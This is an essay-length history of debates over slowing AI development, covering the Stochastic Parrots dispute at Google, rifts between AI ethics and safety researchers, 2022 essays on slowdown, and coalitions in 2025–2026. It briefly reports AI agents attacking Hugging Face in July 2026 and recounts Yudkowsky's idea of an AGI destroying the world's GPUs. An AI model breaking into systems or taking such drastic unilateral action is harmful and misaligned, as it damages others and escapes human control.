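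Growth on this scale used a lot of energy. An earlier study had estimated that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Bender and her co-authors argued that the people harmed by such emissions were seldom the people who benefited. They asked whether residents of the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, should bear the environmental harm of English models when nobody was building similar ones in Dhivehi, the local language. The 284-tonne estimate turned out to be far too high, as Google researchers later calculated that the actual search had released about 88 times less. Google had an interest in that result, but it also had the records. The argument about who bears the harm still holds, though the emissions were much smaller than readers in 2021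 would have thought.

The paper's second complaint was about training data. OpenAI had gathered text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Another collection left out every page containing any of about 400 mostly sexual words, which must also have excluded pages that gay and transgender people had written for each other. Because retraining is expensive, a model may keep repeating old views after social attitudes have changed. The collections were too big to document, so nobody could reliably find such problems afterwards.

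Bender and her co-authors also thought the research was going the wrong way, because higher scores on tests of language understanding brought nobody closer to a machine that understands. A model is trained only on the form of language, never on what the words refer to, and other researchers had shown that models scored well by relying on accidental clues in the tests. Bender and her co-authors called such a model a "stochastic parrot", because it stitches pieces of language together by probability, "without any reference to meaning".

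People find meaning in fluent text anyway, and this causes much of the harm. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" Facebook post as "attack them". Another team had shown that GPT-3 could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, which would let extremists fill a recruitment forum with imaginary supporters with little effort.

Bender and colleagues asked researchers to weigh the money and energy a project would use before choosing it, to talk early to people it might hurt, and to hold "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. They wanted more work on methods that don't need endless data. Their strictest rule was that nobody should collect more data than they could document within the project's budget. The main collection behind GPT-3 was 570 gigabytes, or about 95 billion words at six characters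 a word. One person reading full time would need roughly 3,000 years to finish it. A company that obeyed the rule would have had to build smaller models or hire a lot of people to document the data and wait for them, even though documenting a collection doesn't require reading all of it.

The AI ethics critics addressed their requests to other researchers and did not call for a moratorium. But they asked for immediate restraint, while most of the safety community's public proposals concerned the final period before AGI.

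### The dispute at Google

*Stochastic Parrots* was submitted to a conference in October 2020, according to Sánchez García and Gasser. The following month, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said that if they were not met she would agree on a date to leave. On 2 December she announced that Google had fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that the paper fell short of the company's standard and ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

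Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. She had reportedly been searching her old emails for evidence of how it had treated Gebru. By the time Bender's group presented the paper on 10 March, Google had lost both leaders of its ethical AI team. The published version lists "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether" as its fourth author. Bender named Mitchell and three more contributors, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, in her slides for a talk that September, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (Bender, 2021).

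Gebru and Google still disagree about whether she resigned, but neither denies that managers objected to the paper. Safety researchers who wanted to keep their influence inside AI companies could draw opposite lessons from this. It confirmed that an insider who publicly questions the company's main line of research may lose her job. It also suggested that even a respected team inside a lab has little power over that research, which would mean there was less influence to protect.

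### Different harms and different forecasts

Many safety researchers thought biased text was a minor problem compared with human extinction, while many ethics researchers considered extinction a fantasy and worried about harms such as wrongful arrests. This disagreement alone need not prevent cooperation, because two groups can want the same rule for different reasons. A commenter on Grace's essay made this point about movements for privacy, inclusion and digital democracy, which already opposed the direction of AI for reasons unrelated to AGI.

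Another commenter answered that such movements would ask for privacy laws like Europe's, not a ban on using $10 billion worth of chips for a model instead of $10 million worth. People who consider a disaster imaginary have no reason to fight for measures against it, and the commenter said they sometimes worked against such measures. Some of the movements' leaders disliked ever larger models, but the commenter thought this was a secondary concern for them. The argument is convincing about privacy campaigners but fits Bender and Gebru badly, since their paper was about the size of models.

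A third participant, who had campaigned for privacy on the early internet, said that the movement had failed to stop companies and governments from collecting everyone's data but had done better at limiting what they may do with it, and that demands for fairness and transparency had reached European and Californian law. In 2022 the safety community had little comparable legislation of its own.

The disagreement about capabilities was harder to work around. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued against larger models partly on the grounds that they were not a route to real understanding. Many safety researchers feared larger models because they might be a route to AGI. A safety researcher who repeated the parrot argument would have been telling the public that AGI, the researcher's own greatest fear, wasn't coming. Ethics critics thought that repeating the AGI argument would advertise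 the companies' products.

Sam Bowman, an AI professor, tried to take part in both communities. According to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, he has done research to reveal and reduce bias and reviews submissions to the main AI ethics conference, but he also signed the 2023 statement on extinction and wrote about the "dangers of underclaiming" what language models can do. His worry has held up well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on language models, and the break-in was real whether or not they understood anything. But the harms in the 2021 paper don't depend on the parrot claim either, because a mistranslation can get someone arrested whether or not the model understands language. Both groups treated the question of understanding as more important for choosing a policy than it was.

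### Attention, manners and money

Critics often said that talk of extinction drew attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this in experiments published in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Reading headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured only the concerns of ordinary readers. Legislators have limited time and foundations have limited money, so the critics could still be right that talk of extinction diverted both from immediate harms.

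Differences in politics and style also kept the two groups apart. Bender and her co-authors wrote about privilege, marginalised groups and "hegemonic" viewpoints. The safety community included many libertarians and technology enthusiasts, and its members liked to argue in probabilities. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the result as a "nascent, identity-based conflict". The difference in style probably meant that the two groups had fewer of the casual conversations through which the safety community settled much of its strategy.

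The critics had a more specific objection to the money. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* points out that AI Impacts had received support from four organisations linked to effective altruism, including the Future of Life Institute, whose biggest donation came from Elon Musk. This funding doesn't change how machine learning researchers answered AI Impacts' surveys, though it could influence which questions a group thinks worth asking.

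The safety community's ties to AI labs widened this divide. OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy had funded, built GPT-3, and several of the people responsible for it later founded Anthropic. For the safety community, allying with the ethics critics against larger models would have meant criticising a model its own friends had made. Some insiders saw how this looked from outside. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes safety researcher Daniel Filan, who said in a survey of 17 experts that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something had gone wrong.

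### Allies with other complaints about AI

About a year after Grace's essay appeared, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in a review of it that he could see how easy it would be to slow AI by joining people who worried about other things and cared little about extinction. He thought such an alliance was probably even a good idea. His reason for distance was that he found it hard to be in one without starting to mix up his allies' beliefs with his own.

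His example was the arguments then winning support, about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to romantic relationships. He thought each would count equally against many technologies he considered good for the world. Someone who adopts those arguments to slow AI may end up opposing technological progress in general, which he regarded as the main source of humanity's success. This worry is about honesty, including with oneself, and it would apply even to an alliance that achieved all its goals.

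Barnett (2022), in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, objected to the policies themselves. He wrote four days after Grace's essay came out, while artists were protesting against AI-generated images and raising money to lobby for stricter copyright. He objected to helping the artists get their laws passed, though not to saying "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason". He argued that AI progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and that a law blocking one leaves the other two free to advance. If copyright law limited developers to public domain text, a model might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago, and alignment researchers might lose data they needed. He also argued that a bad law would be hard to replace. He made an exception for AI less than five years away, when there might be no time to hold out for a better law.

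Several readers thought Barnett's post attacked a position that nobody held. One pointed out that almost any rule that makes AI less profitable also slows risky work, and asked for a believable scenario in which stricter copyright would hinder alignment researchers more than capabilities researchers. Barnett's best reply is probably that a small delay now may not be worth the risk of decades of bad regulation. But his argument is about copyright and doesn't carry over easily to the 2021 paper. Careful records of a model's training data would have been useful to safety researchers as well.

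### Attempts at a bridge

Some researchers tried to bring the groups together before the split hardened. In 2018 Seth Baum, who had earlier written about constraints on AI research, argued that the dispute between "presentists" and "futurists" was misplaced. He thought the important division was between people who build AI because it is intellectually interesting and people who want it to benefit society, and that both presentists and futurists belonged in the second group. He expected that emphasising near-term AI would often be wise, because more people in government and computer science cared about it.

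In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the divide a mistake. They said the two sets of concerns were connected, for instance because work on making today's systems reliable and understandable may help with later ones, and because early rules can shape later rules. In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Neither label fits, for example, a person who studies today's recommendation algorithms because of what they could do to democracy over fifty years.

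These papers are sensible, but they seem to have changed little. They offered better terms for discussion and some shared research topics, but no common demand that an ethics researcher and a safety researcher could have taken to a company together. Most of their authors also worked at institutes with a particular interest in long-term risk. An invitation from those institutes would not have won over an ethics critic who thought they already had too much money and influence.

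In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argued that the study of existential risk had developed around what they called a techno-utopian approach. This approach combines transhumanism with the view that the number and happiness of future people matter above almost everything. Cremer and Kemp thought it a poor basis for deciding which risks all of humanity should run, because few people share it. They also attacked the assumption that powerful technologies arrive more or less inevitably, which people gave as one reason for not trying to slow AI.

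In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators over the paper, and that some colleagues had urged them not to publish it because funders might turn against them and their institutions. The post was popular, so the movement's ordinary readers were evidently more open to criticism than those colleagues had feared. The colleagues were worried about a critique of the field's philosophy and funding as a whole, so their reaction is weak evidence of how they would have treated a simple proposal to slow AI.

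### The split in public

In August 2022, Kelsey Piper described the division in the Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper 2022). One group worked on problems such as an algorithm that gives women lower credit limits than men with identical qualifications, and the other worked on alignment. Piper thought the two groups were often working on similar problems in practice. For example, research into what goes on inside a model can help uncover both discrimination and deception.

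Gebru was much less conciliatory in Wired on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed that month, wiping out the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's biggest donors. She argued that the movement's billionaires had spent large sums on a dangerous version of "AI safety", and that in the name of preventing a hypothetical catastrophe they had helped finance the companies building the models that did harm. Some people inside the community had made similar criticisms of the grant to OpenAI. Her argument is strongest against donors who funded labs, but it is unfair to safety researchers who took no part in building larger models and would have been glad to see less of it.

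The pause letter of March 2023 offered the clearest chance of an alliance, and its first citation was the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. The paper's four listed authors criticised the letter within days. They agreed with a few of its proposals, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it. But they objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", which they considered hype, and wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

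The critics refused to support a halt to larger models even though they had recommended something close to it two years earlier, which shows how much their stated reasons mattered to them. They argued that if the public believes AI is dangerous because it is nearly superhuman, the companies look impressive, and regulators may prepare for a future machine while ignoring what the companies do now. In September 2023, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* still described "deeply divided factions".

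### Broad coalitions in 2025 and 2026

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, and her CSET colleague Zachary Arnold appealed again for common ground in a Lawfare essay, *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (2024). Supporters of regulation found some the following summer, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Children's safety groups, musicians, state attorneys general and AI safety organisations all opposed the ban, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. The coalition was easy to join because members could oppose the ban for their own reasons without agreeing on a law. The vote left states free to regulate AI but didn't slow its development.

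In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, along with Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. Forming such a wide coalition strained the safety community, which had always contained an awkward alliance between people who wanted to prevent superintelligence, at least for a time, and people who didn't. In a LessWrong discussion, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, one supporter welcomed the statement because it broke up this "conflationary alliance".

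A standing mass movement is harder to find. When Stop the AI Race held a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them men and nearly all white. Many people outside the community are angry about AI for other reasons. In a 2025 poll, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First concluded that the movement has to fight alongside people who worry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, because it can't match the industry's money by itself. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a movement would drop existential risk once it had other causes to pursue, and that a badly run campaign would waste the community's credibility as experts.

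Leicht's prediction can't be checked yet, because no large coalition has written a law from which existential risk could be dropped. There is more evidence for his worry about credibility. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to reach the public. It parted with him about two weeks later, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the labs and burn them down. He said he regretted the wording. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. PauseAI had no part in the attack but had to condemn it.

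The most interesting partner so far is Senator Bernie Sanders, who met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at MIRI's office in February 2026. He had already called for a national moratorium on new data centres, mainly because of AI's possible effects on workers and the power it gives billionaires. Safety researchers who support him will be allied with people who object to electricity bills and noise, and Habryka was nervous about alliances of this kind. But Barnett's objection has much less force here than it did against the artists, because data centres supply computing power, the input that many people who want slower AI most want to limit, whatever their allies think of superintelligence.

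## The essays of 2022 that questioned the norm

At the end of 2021, hardly anyone in the AI safety community openly disputed the arguments against advocating an AI slowdown. In 2022, writers asked in several essays why people who expected AI to kill everyone were not trying to slow it down.

Fast progress in AI helped prompt these essays. In the first week of April 2022, Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions. In May, DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption photographs and move a robot arm. Many people in the community came to expect advanced AI sooner.

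### Yudkowsky's two posts

At the start of April, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, so MIRI would try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale, a project that doubles the odds earns the same dignity whether they start at 1 to 1,000 or at 1 to 2, so people could do worthwhile work without expecting to succeed. He labelled the post an April Fools' joke, which left some readers unsure how literally to take it, but he was just as gloomy in *AGI Ruin* in June.

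*AGI Ruin* lists 43 points, most of them reasons to expect failure. Yudkowsky said he would settle for an AGI that carried out one decisive task, as long as the chance of it killing more than a billion people was less than even. He called such a task a "pivotal act", meaning one that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. His stand-in example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. So his idea of success was itself a worldwide halt to AI, enforced by an aligned AGI. People who accepted that goal but had lost hope of building such an AGI had a reason to reconsider government action. Yudkowsky did not reconsider it, and Grace quotes his remark from April that this wasn't "primarily a social-political problem, of just getting people to listen".

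### Israel, Iran and the quasi-taboo

That same month, the LessWrong user lc accepted the pessimists' view of AGI and compared it to an Iranian nuclear bomb. Israel doesn't rely only on missile defences against Iran. It also persuades allies to impose sanctions, sabotages Iranian facilities and tries to get nuclear scientists to defect. lc argued that an Israeli strategist would not abandon these efforts on hearing that Iran will get the bomb eventually, because every day without an Iranian bomb is worth having. In this comparison, alignment research is the missile defence. By lc's reasoning, people who thought that AGI would be worse than an Iranian bomb and that alignment research would fail should have been working hard to delay AGI. But lc had learned informally that such thinking was "quasi-taboo".

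lc gave the conversation with EleutherAI as an example of what people could do instead. Afterwards the group's members took some steps towards using their language models for alignment research. They had hinted at this in an earlier blog post, so the conversation may not have been the cause, and lc didn't know whether it had any lasting effect. lc wanted someone to found an organisation to do this work full time, talk to researchers more than once, test which approaches worked and help people find other careers.

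Several readers attacked the comparison. One wrote that Iran is one country with a limited number of engineers and centrifuges, whereas AI labs could replace anyone who left. lc answered that people capable of leading research were scarce and that the labs trailing DeepMind were much less effective. But lc conceded that delaying tactics would probably fail once everyone knew that AGI could be built for $1 billion to $10 billion, because DeepMind would have nothing left to publish that could speed up progress.

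That concession has become more important. Nobody knows what AGI will cost, but by late 2025 Alexander's estimate for training OpenAI's next major model was already above lc's range. When progress depends so heavily on hardware, losing a few gifted researchers hurts a lab less, and a government that controls the chip supply has more power over the lab.

One commenter responded to the comparison by asking readers not to harm AI researchers in the way that people accuse Israel of harming Iranian scientists. lc had proposed only persuasion and nonviolent resistance, but a state known for sabotage was a poor example to give nervous readers. Grace later guessed that people dropped the idea of slowing AGI as quickly as they could because it made them think of sabotage or terrorism.

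LessWrong's readers gave the post nearly 650 points, a very high score for the site. One reader took the score as a sign that the consensus against such ideas might never have been real. Another, in a later review, called the post blindingly obvious and said its subject had been outside acceptable discussion for too long.

### A challenge to MIRI

*The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, a LessWrong post that followed lc's in April, questioned MIRI's strategy directly. Its writer listed four ways of avoiding catastrophe:

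1. Move a large part of the field from capabilities research to safety.
2. Solve alignment.
3. Find a simple way to specify human values.
4. Agree internationally to build many narrow AI systems instead of a general one.

The writer then imagined a researcher who is more than 99% sure that the approach they know best will fail and recommends that everybody keep working on it. The writer did not claim that Yudkowsky was such a researcher, but found it hard to see the difference because MIRI had never explained in detail why the alternatives were even less promising.

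Yudkowsky had apparently offered one reason in a comment, where he told optimists about policy to win a ban on gain-of-function research first, since that should be much easier than stopping AGI. The writer replied that the lack of such a ban proved little, because the community had hardly tried for one. Even if banning AGI research were half as hard as alignment, and banning gain-of-function research a tenth as hard as that, neither ban would exist if nobody worked on it. Another reader thought Yudkowsky had picked a good test, because a worldwide ban on one kind of research would face many of the same obstacles as stopping AGI. Campaigners could learn from it, much as MIRI had started with simplified versions of alignment.

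By 2022 there was already some evidence that governments could restrict gain-of-function research. The American government had stopped funding some of it in 2014, but the restriction covered only one country's money and ended after three years, in 2017. A restriction like that would have been useless to Yudkowsky, who thought only a complete worldwide halt would help, but it looks better to someone who thinks a delay of a year or two is worth having.

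### Deliberate overregulation

In July a LessWrong user writing as Norman Borlaug, the name of a famous crop scientist, published *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*. Borlaug wrote that thinking about the shrinking time until AGI had made life significantly worse. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected AGI in about 13 years. Borlaug complained that the community was relying entirely on a few alignment researchers inside the top labs, and proposed campaigning for deliberate overregulation of AI.

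Borlaug quoted a Twitter thread by Kerry Vaughan, who had worked in effective altruism. Vaughan thought people would eventually solve alignment if they had enough time, so the labs were causing the problem by using up that time. He argued that it didn't help much if Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman would refuse to release a dangerous AGI, because every study their labs published and every researcher they trained made it easier for somebody else to build one. This is a good reply to people who wanted to wait until the end to slow down, since a lab that promises to stop later can't recover the time it has already used. Vaughan added that a number of people in the community basically agreed but thought he shouldn't say so.

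A critic replied that heavy rules would mostly slow responsible developers, and so would shorten the valuable period close to AGI before their rivals caught up. But the critic added that if labs with influential safety staff fall behind whenever they act on safety concerns, it is unclear how much good those staff can do without regulation. When another reader asked whether the critic worked for an AI company, the critic declined to say and advised people to assume a conflict of interest.

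A third commenter thought that most opponents of slowdown assumed no practical regulation would be robust enough, and that nobody had properly investigated this.

A year later Borlaug described the post as emotional and not very careful, and recalled that people in 2022 had rejected slowdown for some good reasons and for many that "in hindsight looked pretty dumb". Borlaug now preferred to require that new systems pass safety tests and be reasonably interpretable, meaning that people can understand how they work inside. If enough people became convinced of the danger, governments could later cap the computing power used in training and lower the cap as algorithms improved. For example, if better algorithms doubled what developers got out of each chip every year, the cap would have to halve every year to keep capabilities level. This proposal is much more definite than overregulation, but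 it would require convincing many more people.

### The fossil-fuel community

In August, Scott Alexander linked to lc and Borlaug in an Astral Codex Ten essay, *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, which introduced their question to a much larger audience. His comparison with fossil fuels was a joke in which Greta Thunberg gets bored of protesting and becomes a coal baron. But he took the activist alternative seriously, suggesting that people could glare a little at a friend who went into capabilities research, or campaign for regulation even if they expected it to be clumsy. By his account, European rules on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries.

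He also outlined a possible coalition of organised labour, anti-tech conservatives, civil libertarians worried about surveillance and people concerned about algorithmic fairness. But he concluded that the case for turning against the AI companies was "pretty slim", mainly because a campaign would hurt the friendliest companies most.

Alexander defended restraint without much confidence in the strategy it was supposed to serve. When he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, they said somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be secret. He admired many of them but had seen few breakthroughs, and he asked readers to tell him if they ever worked out what the plan was.

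One writer, replying on LessWrong to the Astral Codex Ten essay, gave another reason why safety researchers didn't behave like environmentalists. Most environmentalists want to replace fossil fuels or use less energy. Only a few spend their careers making pipelines and coal plants cleaner, and they might well go to the same parties as oil executives. The writer argued that AI safety researchers resemble this last group because they agree with capabilities researchers that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the best way to get there. The writer wanted more people to pursue goals such as curing disease directly, without assuming that AGI has to come first.

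This explains the friendships well, but it doesn't fully explain the norm. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, a 2022 essay by Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI, is some evidence for it even among the pessimists. But someone who wants AGI eventually can still want it delayed by 20 years, especially if they think that building it now would kill everyone.

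### Buying time

In *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (November 2022), Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were working on ways to delay AGI and recommended raising the share to 40–60%. Until a few months earlier, they had nearly always encouraged technical people to work on alignment itself.

Like the people who wanted to save delay for the end, they valued time close to AGI most, partly because researchers might by then have AI assistants that made a year of alignment work 5 to 10 times as valuable. They also expected most alignment research to contribute very little compared with the best, so a median researcher might do more good by giving the best researchers another year.

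A commenter called Linch objected, under the copy that Akash Wasil posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that about 300 people worked on alignment and perhaps 30,000 on capabilities, so buying time was on a naive view 100 times less efficient than alignment research. A year's delay gives 300 alignment researchers an extra year each, so a researcher who leaves alignment to buy time has to delay AGI by 1/300 of a year, or about 29 hours, for every year of the new work to make up for the lost research. Cancelling out one of the 30,000 capabilities researchers for a year delays AGI by about 18 minutes.

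Larsen and colleagues guessed that the best alignment researchers were more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median. Suppose that ten of the 300 were each worth 75 median researchers. A median researcher would then do about 1/1,040 of the field's work and would need to buy only about 8 hours to make up for the lost research. That is still far more than 18 minutes, so their case depends on a few people changing what whole companies do.

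They mentioned a technique that made training Google's PaLM about 15% faster, and that Google might not have used if nobody had published it. The technique came from a model EleutherAI released in 2021, so lc had at least been arguing with people whose publications mattered. But a 15% speedup in training one model is much less significant than a 15% delay to AGI.

Larsen and his co-authors took a friendlier approach to the labs than lc, who had drawn a comparison with Iran. They favored retreats that brought together researchers from different companies, clearer papers on how AI systems go wrong, and a project to test whether new models were dangerous, led by Beth Barnes, whose team later became the non-profit METR. They acknowledged that slowing the three most cautious labs might let a less careful one win. They were willing to accept some of that risk for a better chance of solving alignment,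 but Larsen considered it the strongest argument against their position.

A week later the same group, two of them using their LessWrong usernames, published a longer list of ideas in *Ways to buy time* (Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, 2022). Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that about half of the ideas would do harm if many people tried them, and that the best way to carry out the other half was to join a safety or governance team at a lab. He had asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on AI alignment, and only two did so without what he considered a clear flaw. Many could not explain why InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that mostly did what its users wanted, wouldn't keep doing so as it grew. Shah feared that if mass outreach slowed AI at all, it would do so only by spreading false beliefs about AI.

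One reader suspected that few people had practised making the case, and expected to need only one to three months to learn how. Another valued a general sense that the risk was real, whatever its source. Shah answered that the wrong impression could lead to the wrong policy. For example, people who believed that AI was unreliable might keep it away from nuclear weapons but see no need to worry about general-purpose models.

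### Grace's double standard

Katja Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI* on 22 December. When she announced it on Twitter, she said people had "like eighteen reasons" to dismiss the idea out of hand and that she disputed them (copied to the Effective Altruism Forum by peterhartree, 2022).

Grace felt most strongly about the community's uneven standard of ambition. In her imaginary conversation, some people decide to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, work on it for 15 years, and give up. Others suggest trying to stop the dangerous AI instead. The first group replies that this would mean coordinating lots of people, and that they may be arrogant but they aren't delusional. Grace wrote that if people had approached alignment like this, Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

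Political campaigning might call for more caution than technical research, but that hardly justifies refusing to think about it. A small group can make progress on a technical problem without anyone's permission, and if it fails, the world may be no worse off, whereas a failed campaign can make enemies and discredit the next one. The community's technical work carried risks too, as its contribution to the methods behind ChatGPT shows.

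Some of the resistance came from a belief that technology can't be stopped. Grace quoted Nick Bostrom's conjecture that, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is about what happens eventually, so it allows for long delays. To show how weak economic pressure can be, Grace pointed out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. However, penicillin is a better example of neglect than of restraint, and AI was not neglected by 2022.

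Most of the methods she listed for slowing AI were ordinary. Worried people could write opinion pieces and science fiction, or build convincing demonstrations of the danger. Investors could move money from larger models to research on understanding them. Labs could agree in advance on precautions for particular situations, and governments could limit the production and sale of chips. Journals could confirm that a result was correct and record who found it first, but keep the details secret. The physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues arranged something similar around 1940 to keep nuclear research from Germany.

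She also thought people can sometimes act together without a treaty. The whole world avoids eating sand, for example, because eating it is in almost nobody's interest. If AI is as dangerous to its makers as she feared, good information might be enough to stop most of them. Information works less well if early systems make money and the danger comes later.

Grace was more hopeful than Shah about ordinary people. She couldn't remember having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, and mentioned a make-up artist who ranted to her about it at length. But her experience is compatible with Shah's test, in which people struggled to defend the conclusion that her listeners readily believed. A campaign might therefore win public support quite easily and still have trouble directing it towards useful measures.

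Grace's essay got at least 556 points on LessWrong and 339 on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone who curated it there praised her sections on technological restraint. Another reader slightly opposed slowing AI but agreed with her specific arguments and thought the essay deserved the attention. Most of the substantial criticism, such as Shah's worry about overhang, concerned the effects of a slowdown. In a review a year later, Oliver Habryka called the essay one of the most important posts of 2022, though he was unsure how far anyone could slow AI without damaging the community's ability to think clearly.

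### Strep A vaccines and recombinant DNA

Grace based much of her argument on a list of technologies that people had held back over safety or ethics. Matthijs Maas, whose own collection of cases helped inspire the list, thinks people probably underestimate how common restraint is, because technologies that nobody uses are hard to study.

The strep A vaccine example is real, but she overstated it. In 1969, doctors in Boston reported that three children had developed rheumatic fever, which can damage the heart, after receiving an experimental vaccine. In 1979 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) barred strep A organisms and their derivatives from bacterial vaccines, and it kept that rule until the mid-2000s. But researchers began a small human trial of a more modern vaccine in 1999, so the rule did not prevent all trials. Twenty years after the FDA withdrew the rule, no strep A vaccine had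 been licensed. Difficult biology and weak demand in rich countries, where the disease kills few people, must also have held back development.

The example shows that a regulator can obstruct valuable research for decades because of harm to a handful of people. But the rule was not costing any powerful industry a fortune. AI companies would have far more reason and money to fight a similar rule.

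The moratorium on recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different organisms, is closer to what people worried about AI have in mind, because it began before anyone had been hurt. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other leading scientists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 scientists meeting at Asilomar replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier work and still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The American government made similar rules a condition of its research grants in 1976, then relaxed them as the work proved safer than people had feared. By 1982 American regulators had approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

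This pause shows that scientists can stop work over a danger that nobody has yet observed. But it lasted only seven months, covered a few well-defined experiments and cost hardly anyone money. The leaders of the field had called for it, and most researchers depended on government grants. AI labs in 2022 depended on investors, and their leaders had not asked for a pause. The episode is therefore a much better precedent for a short halt that the labs agree to among themselves than for a long one that outsiders impose.

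### "We can't prevent progress" in 2026

Grace returned to the subject in *We can prevent progress* (2026), which first appeared on her blog, *world spirit sock puppet*. She was responding to people who dismiss the idea of stopping AI by saying that nobody can prevent progress. She objected that they were using "progress" to mean both new technology and things getting better. She repeated much of her 2022 list and asked whether anyone thinks the FDA fails to slow the pharmaceutical industry. Someone might answer that the FDA aims only at safety and slows the industry as a side effect, but she was happy to accept the same arrangement for AI. She also wondered how money and regulation could speed technology up, as everyone seems to believe, but not slow it down.

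One commenter referred her to Allan Dafoe, who makes a more sophisticated case for inevitability. Dafoe has argued that any society can refuse a powerful technology, but that military and economic competition tends to favour the societies that adopt it. This is a serious objection to giving up AI permanently, but a weaker one to delaying it by a few years, because such competition usually takes much longer than that to produce a winner.

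Another commenter accepted that a government could slow AI but expected it to slow safety research at least as much. In 2022 Grace had argued that clumsy regulation would be enough, because obstructing an industry takes much less understanding than helping it. If a rule reduces the speed of capabilities research to a fraction c of what it was and that of safety research to a fraction s, the amount of safety work finished before AGI is multiplied by s/c. A rule that slows capabilities by 20% and safety by 30% therefore delays AGI but leaves about 12% less safety work done when it arrives. If the rule slows both equally, the amount of safety work stays the same, and everybody still gets the extra years. Clumsy rules may therefore satisfy someone who values the years themselves, but anyone who wants the time for alignment research has to care about how the rules are written.

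The most detailed criticism came from a commenter who argued that no technology on Grace's list had all the features that make AI hard to stop. The commenter said there was no scientific consensus about extinction from AI and no concrete case that would persuade an ordinary person, and that stopping superintelligence would have enormous economic costs and require fast international agreement. By contrast, drug regulation grew stricter after the thalidomide disaster, and everyone can understand a nuclear meltdown. The recombinant DNA moratorium partly answers the point about concrete cases, since it came before any accident, but its economic costs were low.

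Somebody replied that other technologies on the list had faced the same economic and international obstacles, and that nobody was proposing to take away existing language models. They saw the lack of consensus as work still to be done, since the arguments' failure to persuade enough people so far did not prove that they couldn't. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was at least a concrete case of AI agents doing damage, although a break-in is far from extinction.

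## Taboo or considered judgment

At least five explanations could account for why people who feared AI said so little in public about slowing it. A taboo may have made the subject uncomfortable to raise. People may have thought about slowdown and decided against asking for it (considered judgment). They may have wanted it but kept quiet for tactical reasons (strategic silence). Some may have been protecting their jobs, grants or friendships. And the community may have attracted people who liked technology and technical puzzles so much that political restraint seldom occurred to them.

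All five would produce the same public silence, but they lead to different expectations about what went on behind it.

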